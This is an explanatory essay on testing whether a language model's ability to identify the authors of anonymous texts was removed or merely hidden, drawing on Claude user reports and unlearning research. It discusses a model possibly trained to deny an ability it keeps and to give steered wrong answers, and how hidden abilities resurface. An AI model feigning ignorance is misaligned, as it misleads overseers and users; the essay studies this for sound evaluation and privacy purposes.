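# Evaluating whether authorship attribution ability was removed from a language model

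## What it means to remove authorship attribution from a language model

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding who wrote a text. Scholars have long done this with stylometry, which measures features of writing style such as word and character frequencies, and have applied it to disputed books, plagiarism and the linking of online accounts. Large language models have acquired a version of this skill by learning to predict text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that the strongest current models can often name the writer of a single unsigned text without web access, writing samples or a list of suspects. This worries people who depend on anonymity, such as peer reviewers and pseudonymous posters, and a developer may respond by trying to train the ability away. A model that no longer names authors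 after such training may still be able to, so the change in behavior alone does not establish that the ability was removed.

Patrick Stevens, by his own account a very minor internet personality, reported in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 reliably named him from two unpublished paragraphs. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, he reported that its successor, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never named him when it did guess. One reader worried that Anthropic was training its models to pretend. The two models may differ in many ways that outsiders cannot check, but suppose that safety training did make the difference. What could that training have done?

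### Refusal, denial, lost access and removal

In the simplest case, the model refuses to name anyone, perhaps citing privacy, but retains everything it learned about the writer. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for deleting things from trained models, states that "refusal alone does not establish removal".

A model can also say that it does not know who wrote a text although its weights hold the information. This is denial. Training may have taught the model to say "I can't tell" or to give a wrong name, but the model can also misjudge its own ability. Stevens noticed that Opus 4.7 tended to insist it could not do the task and then did it. Denial is harder to detect than refusal because a trained failure looks the same as a genuine one. However, accuracy below chance can reveal it. With ten candidates and no information, a model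 picks the true author about one time in ten. If it picks the true author only one time in fifty, something in the weights must be steering it away from the right name.

A model can also lose access to a name, meaning that the information is still in the weights but the model makes a real attempt and can't produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) made this distinction for ordinary facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could produce it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to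 recall 25–33% of them. Across the models in the study, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not state directly.

In that study, models did worse on backward questions, which gave the later item in the source text and asked for the earlier one, but they recognised the right answer in a multiple-choice list equally well in both directions. Naming the author of a text may also be a backward question, because a byline usually comes before the text. Calderon and colleagues did not test authorship, so this parallel is a guess. If it holds, a model could fail to produce an author's name but still pick it from a list.

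After removal, the model's weights no longer contain the link between a writer and their writing, so neither a cleverer prompt nor more reasoning can recover it.

Refusal, denial and lost access are all forms of suppression, in which the weights still encode the ability but ordinary use does not show it. Real cases are probably mixed. A single training run might erase some details about a writer, make others inaccessible and also teach the model to refuse, and it might do this for one writer but not another. The model's refusals about Stevens look like suppression of some kind. Its wrong guesses about him fit denial, lost access and removal about equally well, and they would also fit a model that had never learned much about him.

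### Why the ability arises without anyone teaching it

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Different people continue the same sentence differently, so a good guess about who is writing improves the prediction. Elementary probability makes this exact. For a next token $y$, the text so far $x$ and possible authors $a$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, a).$$

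$P(y \mid x, a)$ describes how author $a$ would continue the text $x$, and $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the text so far. A perfect predictor behaves as though it kept an estimate of who is writing and refined it with every sentence. A real network need not compute the sum in this form, and "author" may mean only "someone who writes like this", but training to predict text still favors inferring who is writing.

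Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, showed that language models can be used to identify a book's author. They trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, using 643,041 tokens per author. They then scored every model on books it had not seen, using cross-entropy loss, which is roughly how poorly the model predicts each token, on average. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on a held-out book's author had the lowest loss on that book, so choosing the model with the lowest loss always identified the correct author. For every author but Twain, the difference in loss was statistically clear after one or two training epochs.

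The same researchers also retrained the models on altered texts. When they removed the content words and kept only function words such as "the" and "of", the models still learned author-specific patterns for five of the eight authors. Models trained on content words alone did so for six, and models trained on parts of speech alone did so for three. Whole books by eight classic authors make an easy test, and chatbots aren't built from a separate model for each author. Still, the result suggests that the ability would be hard to remove cleanly, because the signal is in both vocabulary and function words, which a model has to use correctly to write English.

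The names come from elsewhere in the data, such as bylines on web pages and usernames on forum posts. A model that learns to predict these names along with the text can connect a writing style and a set of subjects with a name. Consistent with this, Desai and colleagues found that models name almost none of the writers they rate as completely unfamiliar.

### Two abilities under one name

Recognition from memory means that the model names an author using what it learned in training, without writing samples in the prompt. The simplest test is open-world naming, in which the model must produce a name without a list of candidates. Comparison of supplied texts means that the model matches an unsigned text to one of the writing samples in the prompt.

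Stylometry has mostly worked with known candidate authors. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) defines attribution as identifying the author of an unknown text from a set of known authors. It distinguishes closed-set attribution, where the true author is always among the candidates, from open-set attribution, where the true author may be missing and "none of these" can be the right answer. Authorship verification is a related task that involves only deciding whether two texts have the same author.

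Comparison does not require any stored knowledge of the writer. A method from Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, makes it easy to see why. A model first rewrites each text in a neutral style. A pretrained model then receives one worked example, the neutral version of a text $t_1$ followed by $t_1$ itself, and after it the neutral version $N(t_2)$ of another text. The score is the log-probability that the model assigns to the real $t_2$:

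$$\mathrm{OSST}(t_2 \mid t_1) = \log P\left[\,t_2 \mid N(t_2);\ t_1, N(t_1)\,\right].$$

The neutral version reveals the content of $t_2$, so the example can add mainly style. If the two texts share a style, the example raises the score. To attribute a text, the researchers average the score over each candidate's samples and choose the candidate with the highest average.

This procedure never trains a model on authorship. Even so, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose the right candidate 71%, 70% and 89% of the time on three English fiction benchmarks, compared with 33%, 46% and 70% for a Gemma model with 1 billion. Size did not help on a noisy set of corporate emails, where accuracy stayed between 21% and 24%. Models evidently learn to compare texts during ordinary pretraining, and larger models do it better on clean data.

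A model could lose the ability to name an author from memory but still be able to match a text to writing samples in the prompt. Suppose a developer deletes every link between a blogger's name and her way of writing. The model should then fail to name her from an unsigned post alone. But if the prompt includes three of her signed posts and samples from nine other people, the model may well match a new post to her, as it could for a writer it had never encountered. Conversely, training that impairs a model's use of examples in the prompt could destroy its ability to compare texts while leaving the stored names intact. Both predictions are inferred from what each ability relies on, not from an experiment that removed one and measured the other. A claim of removal has to specify which ability it means, and a tester has to check both.

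### The standard for removal

The most usable definition of removal comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of how it means to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. Their "gold standard" is a matter of price. Restoring the ability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never developed it. One can write this as a ratio:

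$$R = \frac{\text{cost of restoring the ability in the treated model}}{\text{cost of teaching it to a reference model}}$$

A reference model is a comparable model that never had the ability or never saw the authors in question. Cost can be measured in training examples, computing time or money, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same measure. A ratio near 1 indicates that the training removed the ability, while a ratio near 0 indicates that the training only hid it.

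Even full removal, as defined by the ratio, could leave a prolific blogger only slightly safer than before. Her archive is online and the model already reads English well, so teaching it to recognise her may take little training, and anyone with the archive could restore the ability with the same small amount. The ratio is hard to apply to the comparison of supplied texts because that ability comes from pretraining itself, and it is hard to say what an equally capable reference model without it would look like.

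Shah and colleagues allow that partial progress toward the gold standard still reduces risk by making an ability harder to restore, particularly in closed models that users reach only through an interface. Such users can write prompts but cannot change the weights, so suppression that survives determined prompting may be enough. It stops being enough if the developer also sells fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) or if someone steals the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model privately and unmonitored, and the developer cannot take the release back, so suppression only delays the ability's restoration.

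How thorough removal must be also depends on the reason for the request. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppressed output. A writer who invokes a legal right to erasure could therefore have a claim to removal even if the model is available only through an interface. A product can still have access to information removed from its model, because retrieval, stored memories and tools can bring it back, as Xu and colleagues point out. For example, a chatbot with web search might look up what its weights no longer contain.

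### Refusal training and unlearning

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on a mixture of ordinary helpful exchanges and refusals of harmful requests. Some of the data are demonstrations for the model to imitate, such as a request to unmask an anonymous reviewer followed by a polite refusal. Other data consist of two replies and a label for the better one, and the model learns from these by reinforcement learning or a related loss. Both kinds of data change which replies are likely after certain requests, without penalising the model for being able to identify an author. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of such training is shallow. One group of researchers described fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the base model already had, and another traced most of the effect of harmlessness training to the first few tokens of the reply. That work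 concerned harmful requests in general, but it gives little reason to expect that refusal training removes a model's ability to attribute authorship.

Unlearning is further training meant to delete particular knowledge or abilities. Its ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by retraining from scratch without the unwanted data. Since that is rarely affordable, most methods start from the finished model and minimise a forgetting loss on the unwanted data together with a retaining loss on everything the model should keep. The methods differ mainly in the forgetting loss. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse and pushes down $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the unwanted text $y$ after a prompt $x$. That quantity has no lower limit, so the push never lets up and can ruin the model's general abilities. Negative preference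 optimisation (NPO) tames it by minimising, in a slightly rearranged form,

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the outset this pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. As the probability of the unwanted text falls below its original value, the loss approaches zero and the push dies away. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. When the model reads the unwanted material, training steers its activations towards random vectors, which leaves the later layers little to work with.

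Ren and colleagues classify these methods by their intended effect. They count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU and fine-tuning on answers like "I don't know" as suppression. But their survey also reviews findings that many removal methods may in practice behave like suppression, and Shah and colleagues say it is contested whether any recent method truly removes knowledge from the weights.

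Unlearning needs a set of data to forget, and Xu and colleagues warn that a fact or capability may come from records that nobody can identify. To remove a model's ability to recognize a particular writer, a developer can collect her posts, but the collection will miss some of the quotations, reposts and replies that also preserve her style. The general ability to compare the authorship of two texts has no obvious set to forget, because every text by an identifiable author contributed to it.

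### What each state predicts

No single test separates the four states. Asking the model who wrote a text, with or without a list of candidates, shows only what it will answer. Two other kinds of test provide more evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to find out what information they carry. A recovery test fine-tunes the treated model on a little data and measures how fast the ability returns. Both tests should also be run on a reference model, because a probe may detect stylistic information that any competent model would represent, and any competent model can eventually learn to recognize a new author.

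The table shows what to expect when the model has to recognize an author from memory, given the candidates' names but no samples of their writing. Comparing supplied texts requires separate tests.

| State | Open-world naming | Closed set of names | Probe | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines; often right if it does answer | Declines; well above chance if it does answer | Finds the author about as well as before treatment | Ability returns very fast |
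| Denial | "I don't know", or wrong names | Near chance, or suspiciously below it | Finds the author about as well as before treatment | Ability returns very fast |
| Lost access | Mostly wrong; longer reasoning rescues some names | Above chance | Finds the author, perhaps less clearly | Ability returns faster than the reference model learns it |
| Removal | No better than the reference model | No better than the reference model | No better than on the reference model | Ability returns about as slowly as the reference model learns it |

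## User reports that a newer Claude model stopped recognising writers

Others had tried this before Stevens. In April 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, several writers reported that the model could name them from text they had never published. The claim that Opus 4.8 lost this ability relies on a comparison with those reports, so it can't be more reliable than they are.

### The April reports on Opus 4.7

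In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described giving Opus 4.7 a 125-word excerpt from a draft column about the television series *Servant of the People*. The model named her as the most likely author. She then tried texts that were less like her published work and compared the answers with those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

| Piper's unpublished text | Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
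|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

SFist (2026) quoted a post in which Piper said that other models generally give "flattering wrong answers". Those answers are some evidence that the subject of each text did not plainly point to Piper, although the other models may have had less information about her. The previous Claude model, Opus 4.6, had also failed on the film review a week earlier.

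Piper took steps to rule out leaks from her account. She turned memory off and used incognito mode. She got the same result through the API, which bypasses the chat product and its stored settings, and a friend got it on his own computer. One reader's experience showed that stored settings can affect the answer. At first the model kept giving him other names, and he realised that most of them came from a list of favourite writers in his personal preferences, which the model had access to even in incognito mode. After he deleted the list, it repeatedly named Piper.

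Piper's checks could not rule out clues in the texts themselves. The application essay was about competitive debating, which she had written about publicly. Another reader suggested that the request might also be a clue. If the training data showed Piper asking chatbots to guess authors, any request to guess an author would make her name more likely, even before the model read the sample. A tester could check this by sending the same request with other people's texts and counting how often the model answers "Kelsey Piper". Piper accidentally ran a similar test when she submitted messages that a friend had posted in a group chat. Opus 4.7 failed to name the friend but guessed two other members of the group, one of whom was Piper.

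Neither that friend nor the others whose drafts Piper tried had much public writing, and the model identified none of them. It often named someone from the same social circle, so it may have been recognising the group's shared habits and then picking its best-known member. For a prolific writer, this method would give the same answer as recognising the individual's writing.

Other writers soon repeated the test. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a segment of his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence than Piper's, because the model may have seen the book, or quotations from it, during training. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter passages to see how few words it needed to identify her. It needed 1,441 words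 of a romance novel started almost 20 years before, 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. The last figure is the best result from several passages, so we can't infer from it how often 124 words would be enough.

Stevens's own test was in some ways the most striking, because he is much less well known. In *Claude knows who you are*, he gave the model a description of a jiu-jitsu move that he had written the day before. He thought the training data linked him to the sport in at most three passing comments. His request also included a paragraph of framing in his own prose, which gave the model more of his style, but he never got his name from the framing alone. He estimated that the model identified him at least 90% of the time on the first day and about 15% of the time on the next, in what he believed were the same conditions.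 He could not explain the drop, but noted that the date in the system prompt (the instructions that the chat product adds before the user's message) had changed.

His readers' results were just as uneven. One submitted the jiu-jitsu text twice and got only the names of other people from the same online community. Another blogger found that Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini all named him from three short paragraphs, but none identified him from four drafts of his 2003 college application.

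### What users saw in Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 at the end of May. Stevens tried prompts as close as he could get to those that had worked on 4.7, and got refusals and wrong guesses. He did not say how many attempts he made.

The older model, Opus 4.7, had also refused at times. Piper had needed a more elaborate request before it would identify the writer of a college application, and Stevens had warned that it sometimes needed encouragement. The newer model differed in that its guesses were wrong even after it agreed to make them.

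Other users reported similar results, though not consistently. One found that Opus 4.8 did worse than 4.7 on a small set of samples, most of them his own. Another gave both models his article about Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, using the same prompt and high reasoning effort. Opus 4.7 named him at once. Opus 4.8 offered names only after four turns of persuasion, and his was not among the first twenty. Earlier, however, Opus 4.8 had identified the same user from 500 words of a forthcoming post with the most obvious clues removed.

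That single success deserves more weight than a single failure, because open-world naming has so many possible answers that a model with no information about a writer will almost never guess the right name. If the report is accurate, Opus 4.8 could still recognise at least one person by style, subject or both. But Claude models had been able to name this writer for several versions, so his case is weak evidence of what Opus 4.8 retained about a minor figure like Stevens.

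### Rival explanations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report for Opus 4.8, neither confirms nor excludes the suspicion that the company trained the model to pretend not to recognise writers. Its table of contents lists no test of authorship attribution or privacy. It reports substantially fewer needless refusals than with Opus 4.7, so a rise in refusals on this one subject would run against the general trend. That makes training aimed at the subject a little more plausible. But refusal training alone should not make the model's guesses worse. To explain Stevens's wrong answers, the training would also have to teach the model to deny recognising a writer, or the model would have to guess carelessly after a user repeatedly pressed it to answer.

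There is little evidence that Opus 4.8 was a weaker model overall. Anthropic launched it as an improvement on 4.7 across benchmarks, and the system card reports better results on nearly all evaluations. It could still have lost specific abilities, and the card documents one such loss. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but removed this training for Opus 4.8 after finding that it contributed to dishonest behavior. In a simulated shop, Opus 4.8 behaved better than 4.7 but made less money, because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Its ability to name authors could also have declined as an unintended side effect of a change Anthropic made for another reason.

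Anthropic could also have changed the training data. Filtering out usernames or including a smaller share of blogs and forums would weaken the link between minor writers and their prose but leave famous writers recognisable, which is roughly the pattern in the reports. The developer Simon Willison noted that both models have a training-data cutoff of January 2026. One model is therefore unlikely to have seen months of writing that the other missed, but the content of their datasets could still differ. Anthropic does not say in its card's account of the training that the two models share a pretrained base. If they do, both started with the same knowledge of writers and the change came from later training, which more often hides an ability than erases it.

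The remaining explanation is honesty training, on which the system card is more helpful. Anthropic trains Claude "to decline to answer when it is not confident" and to avoid claiming capabilities it lacks. On four tests of factual recall without web access, Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers of six models, mainly because it abstained more. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was about the same as Opus 4.7's. A model with this training might well decline to name an author, particularly since Claude models already tended to believe they could not do the task.

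Honesty training does not easily explain the wrong guesses, however. Suppose that Opus 4.7 answers for all of 100 texts and gets 40 right, while Opus 4.8 is equally able to identify authors but answers only for the 30 texts where its confidence is highest. If its confidence is informative, it should be right on more than 40% of those 30. Stevens instead saw fewer answers, none of them correct. His testing method may explain the mismatch, because pressing a cautious model to guess produces the low-confidence answers it would otherwise have withheld.

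The explanations can be true in combination, but they make different predictions for tests that later sections describe.

| Explanation | When the model must pick from a list of names | On other tasks | In a recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse or deny | Well above chance if it only learned to refuse; near or below chance if it learned to deny | No change | Ability returns very fast |
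| General regression | Worse than Opus 4.7 for all writers | Worse on many unrelated skills | Slow or incomplete return |
| Changed training data | Near chance for writers missing from the data, unchanged for others | Knows fewer facts about the same missing writers | About as slow as for a writer the model never saw |
| Honesty training | About as accurate as Opus 4.7 | Abstains more on any uncertain question | Ability returns very fast |

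Refusal training and honesty training are the hardest to tell apart, because both leave the ability in the weights. A tester could ask the model for obscure facts that it has learned roughly as well as the writers' styles. Honesty training should make it abstain more on both kinds of question, while refusal training should do so only on questions about authorship.

Anthropic could run a more direct test by giving the jiu-jitsu text to a "helpful only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and, according to the system card, exists during training. If that version named Stevens and the released model did not, the safeguards would be the likely cause. If both failed, the cause would more likely be the data or training that the two versions share.

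### Why a run of failures proves little

Stevens reported no successes at all, which sounds decisive. How decisive it is depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that the model's true chance of naming the author is $p$ on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains reasonably compatible with such a run, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

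$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 30 failures and no successes, the true rate could still be about 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). A reference model that had never seen the writer would score close to zero, so a tester cannot tell from 30 failures whether the ability was removed or still works one time in ten. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

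A 10% success rate would also be enough to hurt someone. An investigator who gave the model 20 posts from one pseudonymous account could expect about two correct answers, and a name that came up twice would stand out if the wrong guesses were spread across many names.

Refusals make the estimate less certain because a refused attempt doesn't show whether the model could have named the writer. If 24 of 30 attempts end in refusal and the other six in wrong names, then $n$ is 6, and the true rate of correct names among answered attempts could be as high as 39%.

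The attempts also have to be independent, and those in the user reports probably were not. Thirty runs on one paragraph mostly measure how well the model does on that paragraph. Stevens's success rate on Opus 4.7 fell from 90% to 15% overnight, so a whole day's attempts can share some hidden condition. The fall also makes the comparison with Opus 4.8 unclear. Three straight failures would have a probability of one in a thousand if the expected success rate were 90%, but at 15% it would take 19 straight failures for the probability to drop below 5%.

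Selective reporting also skews the evidence. One sceptical reader pointed out that if very many people try the test and a handful succeed, those few will write about it and the rest won't. This makes Opus 4.7 look more skilled than it is. The bias probably works the other way for Opus 4.8, since users it still identifies have no change to report. The prompts also favoured Opus 4.7, because users had refined them on that model and kept what worked. Even an equally able successor could be expected to do somewhat worse on them.

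The users also did not hold the product constant. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic began letting users of its chat website choose how much effort the model puts into a task, and few of the reports mention this setting. How people access the model can matter too. Desai and colleagues later found that another Claude model failed to answer far more often through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than through the API. A fair comparison would send the same texts to both models through the API, with the same prompt and effort setting, and would count refusals separately from wrong names.

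### Why later models do not settle the question

Desai and colleagues found that Claude models released after Opus 4.8 name many writers from a single text, but they did not test Opus 4.8 on this task. Finding out whether Opus 4.8 kept the ability requires testing its own weights, because later models have different ones. Anthropic may have trained those models on more text, or on a different selection of text, and they could have learned to recognise writers afresh even if Opus 4.8 had truly lost the skill. The later successes do suggest that Anthropic either had no lasting policy of suppressing the ability or did not manage to enforce one.

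## Tests that ask a model to name the author of a single text

Most of the users who compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 tried a few of their own texts and reported the answers. An open-world naming test does much the same with many texts and under fixed conditions. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues reported such a test on 18,677 texts. They wanted to measure the threat to anonymity and did not compare any model before and after an attempt to remove the ability, but their results show what could distort such a comparison.

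### Texts that no model has seen signed

If a model's training data included a text with its author's name, the model can name the author by recalling that document, without recognising the writing style. Researchers call this contamination. Desai and colleagues guarded against it by using private texts and very recent ones.

Most of the private texts are 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Hal Daumé III, one of the study's authors, was a program co-chair of the conference. He alone ran the experiments on these reviews, with approval from his university's ethics board. Another 398 private reviews came from six volunteers, four of them authors of the study.

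The recent texts all appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They are 1,559 reviews from 47 journals that publish their peer reviews, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The researchers used the release date because a model's stated training cutoff usually covers only pretraining, and a developer may use newer text in later stages of training. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the study, was released after these texts appeared, so the only evidence that it wasn't trained on them is its stated cutoff of June 2026.

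The texts in a before-and-after test have to be newer than both models. Suppose a developer releases the treated model six months after the original. A post written between the two releases could be in the treated model's training data but not the original's. The treated model might name the author from a memorised byline even if it had lost the ability to recognise the writer.

People increasingly write with AI, which complicates tests on very recent texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews, and the models named the reviewer for only 1–4% of the flagged reviews. A tester who collected one set of texts before treatment and a new set a year later might see accuracy fall just because more of the new texts were written with AI. It is safer to test the treated and untreated models on the same texts.

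### Scoring and results

The models worked without tools and had to list their evidence, give their best guess at the author even when unsure, and state a confidence between 0 and 1. Nearly all the runs used an API. In an early trial through Claude Code, the model had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written.

For every set of texts except the ICML reviews, the researchers accepted only an exact match, ignoring titles, accents and punctuation. For the ICML reviews, they also accepted abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names. This change alone raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 50.1% to 55.4%, so a tester has to choose one matching rule before comparing two models. The model could name any co-author of a paper, but it had to give the exact username for a Reddit comment.

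The table gives the percentage of answered texts for which each model named the right person. For journal reviews and papers, it leaves out the texts that Pangram flagged as AI-written.

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Volunteers' private reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
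| Journal reviews | 39.3 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 24.1 | 9.9 |
| Papers | 57.3 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 10.1 |
| Stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Fable 5.2 scored 78% on reviews from the Nature family of journals, many of them written by prominent experts. Even the low scores in the table are evidence of some attribution ability, since guessing would score close to zero.

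The averages depend heavily on whose texts are in the sample. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. When the researchers gave every Reddit user equal weight, its accuracy fell from 31% to 24%, because the most active users were easier to name and had also contributed more comments. The volunteers' reviews are an extreme case, because all 398 texts come from six people and can support conclusions only about them. Of these texts, 266 are ordinary reviews and the rest are short summaries of other people's reviews. Two senior reviewers wrote 174 of the ordinary reviews, and Opus 5.5 named them 66% of the time, against 23% for the other four volunteers.

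Length matters too. Fable 5.2 named the authors of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

To measure how much chance affects the results, the researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. Overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. Of the 1,240 comments with five valid answers, the model named the right writer in every run for 25.0%, in some runs for 11.8%, and in none for 63.2%. It therefore named the writers of about 37% of these comments at least once, compared with about 31% in any single run. Someone trying to unmask a writer can ask more than once, so the 37% figure is more relevant to a claim that the ability was removed.

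Because of the mixed cases, a test built from texts that the original model got right in a single run would include some lucky successes. On the figures above, the same model would fail on roughly one in ten of those texts if it were run again. On smaller samples, the overall score also varies between runs. In three runs on 176 texts of various kinds, the unchanged Opus 5.5 scored 21.6%, 23.3% and 25.6%. A before-and-after test therefore needs several runs of the original model to show how large a fall must be to exceed this variation.

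### Which authors can reveal a loss

The researchers also gave each model only a person's name or username, in a separate request, and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0.

A test on the first group would give 0% both before and after treatment. The tester could truthfully report that the treated model named nobody, but that would not be evidence of removal, because there was no ability to remove. This can happen by accident if the tester picks ordinary people without first checking that the model can name them. Opus 5.5 did not name the writer of any of the 71 stories by people without a profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. On Reddit, it named no one who had been inactive in the forum during the previous year, but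 it correctly attributed 36% of comments by users with more than 500 posts there.

A test that uses only very famous authors might miss a partial loss of attribution ability. Fable 5.2 named the author of every story by a writer with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings, and a model could lose much of its information about such a writer and still give the right name. The test also needs writers whom the original model identifies often but not always.

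The tester should not use the treated model's own ratings to determine which writers it can recognize, because training a model not to name people may also train it to answer that it does not know them. The original model's ratings are better, and another model's can be used if the original is no longer available. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 56% of the stories by writers whom Argon rated at least 1.5, but only 0.7% of the other stories.

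Measures that do not involve a model are less accurate but harder to bias. For Reddit accounts, the researchers compared Opus 5.5's own ratings with the number of posts each user had made in the past year. They scored each measure by how often it ranked an account the model could identify above one it could not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings scored 0.89 and the post counts 0.78.

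High familiarity after treatment does not prove suppression. Suppose the treated model still rates its familiarity with a blogger as 3 but can no longer name her from her posts. The weights evidently hold something about her, but it may be her biography rather than her writing style. The study reports no such treatment of Opus 5.5, yet the model failed to identify many accounts that it rated as familiar. The gap between familiarity and naming is therefore informative only if it grew during treatment.

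### Weak access can look like absence

The effort setting matters most for writers a model has learned little about. Desai and colleagues varied the setting on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. These are Fable 5.2's accuracies in percent.

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| A little familiar | 8.0 | 6.7 | 18.0 | 38.2 |
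| Moderately familiar | 69.7 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Very familiar | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

At low effort, the model is about as accurate on slightly familiar accounts as on strangers. At maximum effort, it attributes more than a third of the slightly familiar accounts' comments correctly. An unlearning method might weaken a model's information about a writer, so that a very familiar writer becomes only slightly familiar. If the accuracies in the table carried over, a low-effort test would then show accuracy falling from 88% to 8%, which looks close to removal, while a maximum-effort test would show it falling from 89% to 38%.

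The figures for this group are uncertain because it contains only 19 accounts. The experiment was also one of the few run through Claude Code, where refusals are common. When the researchers paired the results at the lowest and highest settings, they found a rise from 8.4% to 44.2%. The paired figures probably differ from the others because the model did not answer the same comments at every setting. Still, Opus 5.5 rose from 11% to 34% on the accounts it knew a little, and Argon from 28% to 40%, so the upward trend seems fairly reliable.

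Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary facts. The best models had encoded obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, with a gap of only a few percentage points, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Much apparent ignorance of obscure facts is therefore failed recall, and thinking before answering helps most with these facts. If knowledge of writers works the same way, a treated model's failure to name a minor blogger at low reasoning effort is weak evidence that knowledge of the blogger is gone from its weights.

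Their distinction between encoded and known facts also suggests how to treat conflicting results. They asked each question $q$ about a fact $f$ eight times and let $g(q)$ be the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the set of tasks that supply the original passage, and $Q_f$ is the set of ordinary questions. Success on one task is enough to show that a fact is encoded, however many questions the model fails. Likewise, if a treated model reliably names a writer under one fair set of conditions and fails under five others, it still has the information. To support a claim of removal, the model would have to fail under all six.

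A model that names an author at high effort may have deduced the name rather than recognized the prose. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without letting the model think, because a model can reason its way to a fact it never stored. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of one journal article after noting that the writer called himself a wellbeing researcher, took a particular view of economic growth and happiness, and used British spelling. A model that had lost every link between this man and his prose might still have identified him from these clues. To allow for this, a tester can compare the treated model, at the same effort, with a reference model that knows the field equally well but has never seen the person's writing. If the treated model does better, its advantage is unlikely to come from deduction alone.

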